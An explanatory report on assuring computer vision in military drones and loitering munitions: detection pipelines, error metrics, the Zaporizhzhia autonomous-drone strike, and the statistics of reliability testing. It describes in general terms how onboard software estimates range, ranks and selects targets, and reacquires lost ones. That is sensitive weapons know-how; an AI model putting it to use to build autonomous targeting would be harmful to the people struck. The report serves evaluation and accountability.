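# Assuring computer vision and autonomy on edge devices in defence

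## What does an onboard vision system do, and what would it mean to assure it?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. A growing number of military drones, unmanned vehicles and loitering munitions (flying weapons that search an area before they strike) carry a small computer, called an edge device, that runs a vision model on the platform without needing a remote server. Depending on the system, the software may work out where the platform is, mark vehicles in a video feed for a person to look at, steer a weapon towards an object a person has designated, or choose the object without human input.

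Assuring such a system means building justified confidence that it will do what its users intend, and will not do what they forbid, in the conditions where they use it. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and arranging it in a logical argument so that decision makers can see how much confidence a system deserves. The paper adds that assurance guarantees nothing, and that an assurer who finds no evidence against a system has probably not looked hard enough.

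### From camera frame to steering command

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), published by the Swedish software company Scaleout, gives an unusually complete description of one such system. It explains how the company's engineers put a vision model on a small drone and flew it over snow at Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18 °C. The performance figures are the company's own claims.

The system processes 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. Typically, preprocessing software first shrinks each frame to the fixed size the model accepts and rescales the brightness values. Shrinking the frame can make an object too small for the model to detect. A truck that spans 20 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide spans fewer than 7 when the frame is shrunk to 640 pixels, a common input width for small detectors.

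A detector is a model that marks objects in an image. Scaleout used YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest model in a widely used series. For each object, it outputs a class (in this trial a missile launcher, a command vehicle or a radar vehicle), a box around the object, a confidence score and a timestamp. The score can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked that, for example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score near 0.8 are right. Statisticians call such a score calibrated.

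Software then drops every mark that scores below a set confidence threshold. A tracker links the remaining marks from frame to frame, so the rest of the system deals with one moving truck rather than thirty new trucks every second. Scaleout's software does part of this work by keeping a running average of successive detections of the same object, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

The drone needs to know the truck's distance to steer towards it, but a single camera does not measure distance. Scaleout's engineers infer it from the truck's size in the image. In the pinhole camera model, an object of real height *H* that appears *h* pixels tall is at distance *Z = fH/h*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a 3-metre-tall truck that appears 15 pixels tall is 200 metres away. If the detector draws the box one pixel too short, the estimate becomes 214 metres.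 The software looks up *H* by class, so a wrong class also produces a wrong distance. If the detector mistakes a 2-metre-tall van for a 4-metre-tall launcher, the software will place it twice as far away as it is. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent for single frames, and an average over many frames that came within one or two metres of the true position.

In the last step, the decision, Scaleout's software scores all the objects it has found with a weighted formula, ranks them, and passes the highest-ranked one to a controller that corrects the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second. If the object disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the last known position and searches again. Speed matters at every step. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle that decides to turn three seconds after it has hit a tree. Scaleout puts the delay for detection at about 30 milliseconds, during which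 a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 centimetres.

Errors travel down this chain, so a good score for the detector alone does not show that the drone will end up in the right place. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore asks testers to judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of objects it finds, and an autonomous system by measures of effectiveness, which assess the whole platform on a mission.

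### How to count a detector's errors

Suppose testers cut aerial photographs into square tiles and know which tiles contain a military vehicle. The table gives invented counts for one detector on a test set and on a flight over nearly empty country.

| | Test set | Flight over empty country |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a vehicle | 100 | 10 |
| – marked (correct) | 90 | 9 |
| – not marked (missed) | 10 | 1 |
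| Tiles without a vehicle | 900 | 10,000 |
| – marked (false alarm) | 45 | 500 |
| – not marked (correct) | 855 | 9,500 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 67% | 1.8% |

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector marks. Military testers also call it the probability of detection, according to the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The false alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the detector marks. Precision is the share of marks that are correct. It falls sharply in the second column, although the detector is the same, because over empty country there are a thousand empty tiles that could produce a false alarm for each tile with a vehicle. A precision figure from a test therefore applies to a mission only if vehicles are about as common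 on the mission as in the test.

At 30 frames a second, a detector processes 108,000 frames an hour, so even one false detection per 10,000 frames adds up to about eleven an hour. A tracker that requires detections in several consecutive frames will remove most errors that last a single frame, but it will not remove a boulder mistaken for a vehicle, because the next frame shows the same boulder from almost the same angle. Since consecutive frames are so similar, 108,000 frames of one valley also provide much less evidence of reliability than 108,000 independent tests would.

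Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Research papers on detectors more often report mean average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve for each class, averaged over the classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Mean average precision is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how a weapon will perform. It summarises results across many thresholds, while a fielded system runs at one. It also gives every class the same weight, although mistaking an ambulance for a launcher is far worse than mistaking a radar vehicle for one.

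### Four functions that need different evidence

In visual navigation, the camera supports or replaces satellite positioning. Software compares the ground below with a stored map, or measures how the ground shifts between frames, and outputs the platform's position. An assurer needs to know the position error in metres over flights across different terrain, seasons and light, and how often the software loses its position without reporting the loss. Precision and recall are of little use for measuring either.

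When a model detects objects for an analyst, the analyst decides whether to act on them. False alarms take up the analyst's time. Misses are harder to catch, because an analyst who relies on the model's marks may never look at the rest of the image. The evidence that matters is recall at a number of false alarms an analyst can handle, measured with analysts doing the job. Much current military AI assists people in this way. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published in August 2026, reports that the US systems in use are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drone autonomy still requires significant involvement from pilots.

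Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last part of a flight towards an object that a person has designated. Because a person has already judged what the object is, the class label matters less than whether the tracker stays on that object through blur, smoke and sharp turns when similar objects are nearby. Testers have to fly the complete loop and record how often the weapon ends on the designated object, on a different one, or on nothing. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's forces have advanced furthest in partial autonomy of this general kind, particularly in the air, while human oversight remains critical in engagement decisions.

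With onboard target selection, the software chooses the particular object to engage within an area or class that a person has assigned. The idea predates modern computer vision. Israel's Harpy munition, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a recent camera-based example. In January 2026, a drone with Scaleout's software found several objects on a Swedish range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by with a live link throughout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the mission took less than 320 seconds, about 200 of them for reconnaissance. The flight showed that the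 function fits on a small airframe, but not how often the software would choose wrongly. Measuring that takes many runs over ground that also contains farm machinery, ambulances and objects absent from the training data.

US policy draws a line roughly between terminal guidance and onboard target selection. Directive 3000.09, reproduced in part in the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Because this definition includes groups, a munition that picks one truck from a column designated by an operator may still count as semi-autonomous, even though it performs onboard selection in the ordinary sense.

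A drone can also cross this line during a flight. If it loses its designated truck behind a barn, flies to the last known position and locks on to the first truck it sees, it may have changed targets with no person involved. The directive classifies a weapon by what it can do and what its makers intend, so an assurer has to test whether the weapon behaves as intended. Reacquiring a target after losing track of it is an obvious case to test.

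### Why the model runs on board, and what that costs

The alternative to processing video on an edge device is to send it to a ground station or data centre, which sends commands back. This was the usual arrangement for many years. It breaks down under jamming, limited bandwidth and missions that cannot tolerate delay, three pressures that the trade publisher IDGA names in *Embedded AI in Military Drones Is Redefining Autonomy and Operations*. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second is about 1.5 gigabits a second, more than most tactical radios carry, and compressing it enough to fit the link may blur the small objects that the detector needs. A detection record with a class, a box, a score and a time, by contrast, takes a few dozen bytes. With a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres before each correction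 arrives.

A drone needs a small onboard computer to operate independently. Scaleout's drone uses the Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, a module from the US chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists it at up to 67 trillion operations a second, with 8 gigabytes of memory and a power setting between 7 and 25 watts. The bare module measures 69.6 by 45 millimetres, smaller than a bank card. The developer version, which adds a carrier board and cooling, measures 100 by 79 by 21 millimetres. The larger AGX Orin 64GB reaches 275 trillion operations a second and has eight times the memory, but draws up to 60 watts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which a small and often sealed airframe must get rid of. The computer also draws on the battery that keeps the aircraft flying.

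Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, conclude that models small enough for edge devices will often be worse than state-of-the-art models, and that using them in high-risk contexts may be inappropriate without additional safeguards. Engineers can switch to less demanding algorithms, but CSET cautions that current technology cannot always remove the limits.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI governance institute GovAI, compares small models that run on the drone with large general-purpose models, which can handle varied tasks and interpret context. Small models react quickly but cope badly with complicated situations. Large models can make more complex decisions, but they have not yet performed reliably under variable conditions, and they are too slow for many fast drone tasks. They also need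 too much memory to fit on the drone, so a drone that uses one depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam or exploit. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two, with the most sophisticated autonomy appearing first on remote computers and on a few large, expensive platforms, while cheap mass-produced drones carry simpler systems.

GovAI forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier models will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency hold. The forecast covers only physical fit; the models would also have to run fast enough and perform drone tasks well enough. A larger model may also be harder to assure. Testers can count a detector's errors against a fixed list of classes, but a general-purpose model that interprets a scene and forms a plan has no such list, so someone must first decide what counts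 as an error. GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop evaluations of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh real-world conditions, which suggests that adequate evaluations do not yet exist.

### What an assurer has to show

Defence documents often use the abbreviation TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which Dstl defines separately. A test checks a single function against a pass-or-fail criterion. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system meets the user's need. If a specification requires a detector to find 85 per cent of launchers on open ground, a detector that finds 90 per cent passes verification. It still fails validation if the troops using it mostly face launchers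 under camouflage nets. Machine-learning engineers also call the images they use to tune a model during training "validation data", but good results on those images are not evidence of validation in Dstl's sense.

Dstl also distinguishes two sources of assurance. Process-based assurance rests on how the system was developed, including the procedures used and the supplier's record, while product-based assurance rests mostly on tests of the finished item. An assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence, normally uses both.

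All of this evidence refers to an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the domain might be motorways in dry daylight. For a drone's detector, it might be daylight, no snow, heights between 50 and 150 metres, one model of camera and a list of vehicle types. A failure rate means very little without such a statement, because nobody can tell which conditions the testers should have sampled.

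Decision makers need an assurer to give them a failure rate, the conditions to which it applies, and the confidence that the tests support. An assurer might claim, for example, that within the domain just described, the weapon strikes something other than the designated object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5 per cent of test campaigns of this kind would produce results good enough to support the claim. The unit matters because a failure rate per frame is very different from the same rate per flying hour or per attack. Test data cannot settle what rate is acceptable, so commanders, lawyers and ministers have to decide that, separately for failures that lose a mission and failures that kill the wrong people.

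Dstl ties the amount of assurance a system needs to risk (the likelihood of failure combined with its consequences) and exposure (how many systems people operate and for how long). Airliners need a great deal, while a handful of systems used briefly may need less. Cheap munitions are hard to place in this scheme. Each one flies for only minutes, which looks like low exposure, but an army that launches 10,000, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong strike, should expect ten wrong strikes.

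### Which difficulties are peculiar to defence

Many of the difficulties in this work would also arise in a hospital or a car factory. The Department of Defense states in its AI guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in input, and depend in complex ways on the training data. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no plain interpretation, so testers cannot check the rules one by one. Developers also change their models quickly, and each change can invalidate earlier test results. Dstl identifies a related problem with requirements. In a conventional system, engineers break a high-level aim down into precise low-level rules and test those. In a learned system, part of the requirement is not written down and exists only in the training images.

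Defence use at the edge makes these problems worse and adds others, some of which come from the hardware. Developers usually train a model on large computers and run it on a small one that may store numbers less precisely (engineers call this quantisation), so Dstl advises running most or all of the tests on the operational device. That device is often a mass-market product. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems and reports that US firms had made about 57 per cent of the processors, and that the US parts were mainly commercial-grade electronics. GovAI names the Jetson series as the most widely fielded edge chips and says China and Russia use them too. Dstl notes that assurers can rarely obtain the full design records of such products and must rely more on testing them from the outside.

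The absence of an operator also makes assurance harder. A person who flies a drone by video compensates for many of the model's errors, and nobody records them. The Department of Defense observes that without that person, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, who must foresee what a pilot would have noticed during the flight. A car's vision system also has to handle changing surroundings, but a military system faces an enemy with good reason to study it and create conditions that the tests did not include.

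Evidence from use, which lets carmakers correct their early estimates, is also scarce. Scaleout's drone stores its detections when the radio link fails and sends them when the link returns, but a munition that strikes its target normally destroys its own record. If a munition disappears behind enemy lines, its developers cannot tell whether its radio was jammed or it misidentified a truck.

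## What is known about performance in the field?

The public record contains a good deal of information about which vision systems armies use, but very little about how often those systems fail. Most of it comes from governments at war and companies with products to sell, and both choose what they release. A claim deserves more trust when outsiders can inspect physical evidence, such as wreckage, and still more when whoever confirms it gains nothing by doing so.

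### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The most closely examined case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood and foam, exploded there and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that software on the drone had chosen the final target with no pilot involved. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Russian drones, told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her study, published in April, had already mentioned civilian casualties from another Russian drone, the V2U. The two statements are compatible if those casualties were injuries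 or undocumented deaths.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, lists what led investigators to their conclusion. Wreckage from Molniya attacks on the city contained a video camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same family of edge device that Scaleout uses, but no antenna that would have let an operator steer the drone. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The computer's contents were unencrypted, and investigators found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

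From this, the investigators inferred that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the aim point, most likely the propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

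Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who know the wreckage best but belong to one side in the war. However, reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were Jetson Orins. This is the best-supported fact in the account, because Nvidia had nothing to gain from finding its product there. The company told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade, that it does not sell them in Russia or design them for military use, and that it cannot track them after sale.

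The fatal drone's hardware is less certain. Meduza points out that its wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. Meduza attributes the readable computer to the drone that struck the city, while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from the attack and from intact test drones. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode, so the code may have come from one of those.

The collision with the building was also reported late. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* includes the regional governor's statement from that day, which said that the drone had hit the grounds of the station, killed two people and injured nine. He mentioned neither a building nor autonomous targeting. First statements after an attack are often incomplete, and one of the victims had not yet died, so the difference does not discredit the later version. Photographs of the damaged wall would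 be enough to check the collision, but checking the code would require access to the computer.

### Could the drone have flown a preprogrammed route?

Radio silence and a missing antenna show only that nobody was flying the drone by radio. The Insider describes the missing antennas, together with the computers, as one indication of autonomy. A pilot could have used a fibre-optic cable instead. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. However, a drone with a pilot would have little need for stored images of the terrain.

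A more serious alternative is that the drone was flying to a fixed point, as autopilots have done for decades. A drone without satellite navigation could well need a Jetson to do this. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the day after the strike that the new Molniyas carry no satellite navigation. Kyiv Post describes an established alternative, used on the American Tomahawk missile, in which a computer compares preloaded images of the ground with the view from a camera. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) overlooks this use when it dismisses the fixed-point explanation on the ground that such a drone would not need a Jetson.

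The list of object types in the code is therefore the most important evidence, because software that only followed a route would not need to recognise a propane tank. The list shows what the software could do, but not whether the operators had switched that function on for this flight. DroneXL reports that in some earlier trials with the V2U, a person picked the objective and the software controlled only the last part of the flight. The flight path cannot show whether the function was on either, because the drone hit the wall before it reached anything it might have chosen.

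Onboard target selection is still the more likely explanation, in the limited sense that people chose the petrol station and software was to choose the object within it. This fits the view of Vadym Kushnikov, from the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, that the drone follows instructions set before launch and learned from simulations which objects to look for. An independent laboratory could test it by running the recovered software on recorded video of the approach, and could learn more from a flight log if the computer saved one.

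The strike also fits a longer pattern, which CSIS traces through V2U drones that Ukrainian forces brought down. Those from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, though this judgement also depends mainly on Ukrainian examination of wreckage. DroneXL reports that Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026. The city's air defence officials say the tests have concentrated on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they do not know why.

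### A fatal failure without a classification error

If the investigators are right, the drone killed three people because of a failure in navigation or flight control, not because it mistook one kind of object for another. The planned route may have been too low, or the drone's estimate of its position may have drifted. The software may have had no way to detect a building in its path, or the airframe may have been too slow to climb over it. No published evidence shows which of these explanations is correct.

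Testers who scored the detector on pictures of propane tanks would have found nothing wrong. The failure would appear in a trial that flew the complete approach among buildings, provided the testers counted hitting a wall as a strike on the wrong object. If they excluded such flights as navigation failures, they could report excellent target selection for a weapon that regularly hits apartment blocks.

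If the drone had functioned as its operators apparently intended, it would have set off an explosion at the propane tanks of a working petrol station. Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, says that such places have no military significance. Evidence that a weapon reliably does what its users intend does not show that the intended use is lawful.

Wreckage also reveals hardware faults more readily than vision errors. A broken motor is easy to see, and an unexploded warhead suggests a faulty fuse or a test with the warhead disarmed. A vision error leaves no mark on the airframe. Unless the computer stored its camera frames and detections, investigators cannot tell whether a drone that crashed in a field had mistaken a hay bale for a target, lost track of its position or run out of battery.

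### How reliable are claims that a drone used AI?

Reports from the war apply the word "AI" to very different functions. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has some AI as standard, but in the ordinary version the AI is only terminal guidance. After an operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving patch of high contrast without classifying it as a tank, a car or anything else. StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) calls this component "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence". A count of "AI drones" that includes these trackers is therefore a poor guide to how many drones select their own targets.

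Manufacturers' claims need similar care. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet loitering munition, says the weapon hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports describe improved automatic guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the strike footage looked more like those of a human pilot. In a separate interview, a Lancet operator described switching on an AI function that "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack. Both accounts may be true of different flights. Footage can cast doubt on a claim of autonomy but rarely proves one, because a skilled pilot and a good tracker can produce much the same video.

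Some advertised systems may never have reached the field. Since 2021, Kronshtadt, another Russian company, has promoted swarms of drones that divide tasks among themselves. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded them, and members of the Ukrainian military it spoke to could not confirm encountering one.

### Ukraine's figures for 2026

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that Ukrainian units use more than 70 models of system with AI or computer vision to engage targets, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The ministry made these claims while announcing that six of seven manufacturers had passed a guidance test it ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster.

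The ministry is in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check its statement. The statement does not give the number of hits at either date, so the increase could be from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also omits attempts, misses and strikes on the wrong object. Hits can rise while performance gets worse if attempts rise faster. Suppose units made 200 guided attacks in January and scored 100 hits, then made 5,000 in August and scored 1,000. Hits would have risen tenfold while the success rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent. The figure of 70 models has a similar weakness, because it counts a system that one unit is trying out the same as one that thousands of pilots use every day.

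A useful comparison would be between guided and unguided attacks by similar crews, on similar targets, under similar jamming. Without this matching, guidance could look less effective than it is if pilots use it mainly when they expect to lose the link, or more effective if they reserve it for large vehicles in the open.

The ministry adds that a human makes the decision to use AI, which fits terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described Ukraine's interceptors similarly in a quote published by NV: an operator selects an incoming Shahed attack drone on a screen and gives the order, and the interceptor then homes in by itself. Yet Fedorov has since told The New York Times that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware adds that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous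 mode as early as 2024. Fedorov's admission about Crimea is somewhat credible because it complicates his former ministry's position, but it includes no figures on the test results. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimea tests.

### The Swedish demonstration

Scaleout's bombing flight at Karlskoga in January 2026 was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme called Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA). It took place on a controlled range, where observers could compare the drone's choice with a known layout of objects, an advantage over any combat report. However, most of the public details come from the software's supplier. TechRadar notes that BAE's own release about the three-day event covers the 20 or so companies that took part but does not mention the strike.

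The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, its link stayed up throughout, and the standby pilot did not have to step in. The flight therefore did not test what the drone does when the link fails or the map is wrong.

A drone that chose correctly only one time in five could still succeed on a single flight. The public accounts do not give the number of rehearsals before the demonstration or their results.

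### Why these reports do not yield a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of attempts in which the function was switched on. The reports from Zaporizhzhia give only a partial count of failures and no count of attempts. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) quotes the acting mayor's count of 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured. Nobody has said how many of those drones chose their own aim point. If one drone hit the wrong thing, the failure rate would be about 2 per cent if all 54 chose their own aim point, or about 17 per cent if only the group of six on 6 July did. Both figures assume that every other autonomous drone hit its intended target, which nobody has established. A count of strikes also leaves out drones that crashed on the way or that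 Ukrainian crews shot down.

Even the number of launches is uncertain. CSIS cites a report of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. Beskrestnov told NV in July 2026 that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, while Euromaidan Press put launches towards Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day. The figures cover different periods, areas and versions of the drone, and production has probably grown, but the first two differ by a factor of nearly 14, and so would any failure rates calculated from them.

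The cases that reach the public are not a fair sample either. Units have little reason to publish their misses. Paton Walsh and colleagues mention a video in which Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, publicised nine strikes on petrol stations. A drone without a transmitter sends back no video at all. Investigators learn most from drones that come down intact, but some Russian engineers now try to prevent them from being inspected. Beskrestnov says that one intercepted AI Molniya carried a circuit to destroy the drone when somebody opened the cover.

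A single well-documented case is enough to establish that something can happen. The record therefore supports the claim that forces on both sides use terminal guidance in combat, and makes it probable that Russia has tried onboard target selection over a populated city, with fatal results. It does not show whether such weapons choose the wrong target in 1 attack in 10 or 1 in 1,000, or whether they do better or worse than human pilots. To find out, someone would have to log every launch with the function switched on, the conditions at the time and what the drone hit, if anything.

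## How much can testing and proof show before fielding?

Testers on a range can count both hits and attempts, while combat reports often count hits but rarely attempts. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the rules of a guidance test it ran with Brave1 in September 2026 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each of seven makers brought a multirotor drone able to carry at least 2 kilograms. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for procurement.

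### What three attempts can show

Suppose a drone passes if it hits twice in at most three attempts, and each attempt hits with probability *p*, independently of the others. The drone hits on the first two attempts with probability *p*², and hits once in the first two and again on the third with probability 2*p*²(1 − *p*), so it passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A drone that hits on 90 per cent of attempts passes 97 per cent of the time, one that hits on 70 per cent passes 78 per cent of the time, and one that hits on 50 per cent passes 50 per cent of the time.

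Even a perfect score is consistent with a wide range of hit rates. A drone with hit rate *p* scores three out of three with probability *p*³, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.37. Three hits in three attempts therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is at least 37 per cent (a one-sided lower confidence bound). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine did not publish each team's number of hits. For a team known only to have passed, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 14 per cent.

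The results for the whole group are more informative. If all seven drones had the same hit rate, six passes would suggest a rate of about 76 per cent, with a lower bound of about 49 per cent. But the drones probably differ. Five that hit 90 per cent of the time and two that hit 50 per cent would also produce about six passes on average. In that case, at least one of the six recommended drones would miss half its attacks, and nobody could tell which from the results.

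The test also measured only one kind of success. The published scenario has one target vehicle, with no mention of similar vehicles nearby, jamming, weather or light. A tracker that follows any moving, high-contrast patch, like the one CSIS describes on the ordinary Molniya, might pass on an otherwise empty range even if it could not tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor.

### Why a quick screen can still make sense in war

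Ukraine has many designs to choose from. LB.ua reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the state's Brave1 Market lists 46 AI products. If half of 100 designs hit 80 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, a test requiring at least two hits in three attempts would pass about 45 of the better designs and 11 of the worse ones. The share of good designs would rise from 50 to 81 per cent after at most 300 flights. A buyer who needs drones this month may reasonably accept that 11 of the worse designs get through.

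The argument depends on what happens after the range test. Ukrinform's *Ukraine tests next-generation bomber drones with longer range, secure communication* describes another trial, in which 18 teams flew 20 kilometres under electronic warfare and struck targets. Combat trials were the next step. Odessa Journal's *A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine* reports Fedorov, as defence minister, saying that 80 per cent of resources go to solutions that battlefield data have shown to be effective and 20 per cent to new technology. Under this policy, a weak drone that passes the range test should lose orders once crews report its misses.

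That correction works for misses, which are common and each use up a drone. It works much less well for strikes on the wrong object, which are rarer, do more harm and often leave no record.

### How many flights would a stronger claim need?

Reliability here means the probability that a single trial succeeds. A system with reliability *R* has probability *Rⁿ* of passing all of *n* independent trials. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system whose reliability is *R* or lower would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. That means *Rⁿ* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*.

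| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The number of failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. To support a claim that a weapon strikes the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks, a test team would need about 3,000 attacks without a wrong strike. At 30 flights a day, with one attack per flight, this would take 100 days, on ground containing objects the weapon could plausibly mistake for its target.

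To have a good chance of passing, the developer also needs a system considerably more reliable than the claim. A drone with a true reliability of 95 per cent is well above a 90 per cent requirement, yet it has only a 23 per cent chance of flying 29 times without a failure. This gives developers a reason to repeat the test, which weakens the evidence. A drone with a reliability of exactly 90 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 29 flights without a failure, but a 38 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten such campaigns. An assurer who sees only the successful campaign will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

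These figures assume the trials are independent. Flights on the same morning share the same sun angle, haze, ground and vehicle, so if one fails the others are more likely to fail too. Statisticians can roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of flights in each batch and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose testers fly 30 times a day for ten days and the correlation within a day is 0.1. The divisor is 3.9, so the 300 flights are worth about 77 independent ones. If none failed, they would support a claim of 96 per cent reliability, whereas 300 independent flights would support 99 per cent.

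The trials must also cover the conditions of real use, in roughly the proportions expected in service. If a fifth of real attacks take place over snow and no test flight did, 299 perfect flights support a 99 per cent claim for only four-fifths of the attacks. If every attack over snow fails, overall reliability could be as low as 79 per cent.

### How quickly the conditions multiply

Testers could try to cover every condition deliberately. A simple list might include four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow), four of terrain (field, woodland, village and hillside) and four viewing angles (front, side, rear and above). It might also include three light levels (day, dusk and night), two target states (parked and moving) and two levels of concealment (none and a camouflage net). Even this coarse list has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 768 combinations. Showing 90 per cent reliability in each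 one separately would take 22,272 flights without a failure.

Software testers face the same problem and often use pairwise designs, in which every pair of settings from different factors appears in at least one test. This example has 148 such pairs, and a well-chosen set of 16 flights covers them all. If the detector fails whenever there is snow and the vehicle is under a net, at least one of the 16 flights will include that combination.

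Pairwise testing saves flights but can miss failures that occur only when three or more settings combine. The example has 604 combinations of three settings, and 16 flights can include at most 320 of them, so the tests may never include a netted vehicle in snow at dusk. With one flight per scenario, the detector could also succeed by luck where it usually fails. The share of failures in a pairwise design does not estimate the failure rate in use either, because the design gives fog about as many flights as clear weather, regardless of how often troops meet fog.

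More fundamentally, a learned detector's failures may not correspond to the factors on the testers' list. The detector might miss vehicles beside a certain kind of fence, which nobody thought to include as a factor. It may also work in clear weather and in heavy snow but still fail in light snow, whereas an engineer might reasonably interpolate between test results for a conventional radio or engine.

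### What simulation can recover

A simulator can run 10,000 attacks overnight, repeat one attack with only the sun's position changed, and fly a virtual drone at an apartment building without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense recommends extensive modelling and simulation, together with "live, virtual, and constructive testing", which combines real equipment and crews with simulated ones.

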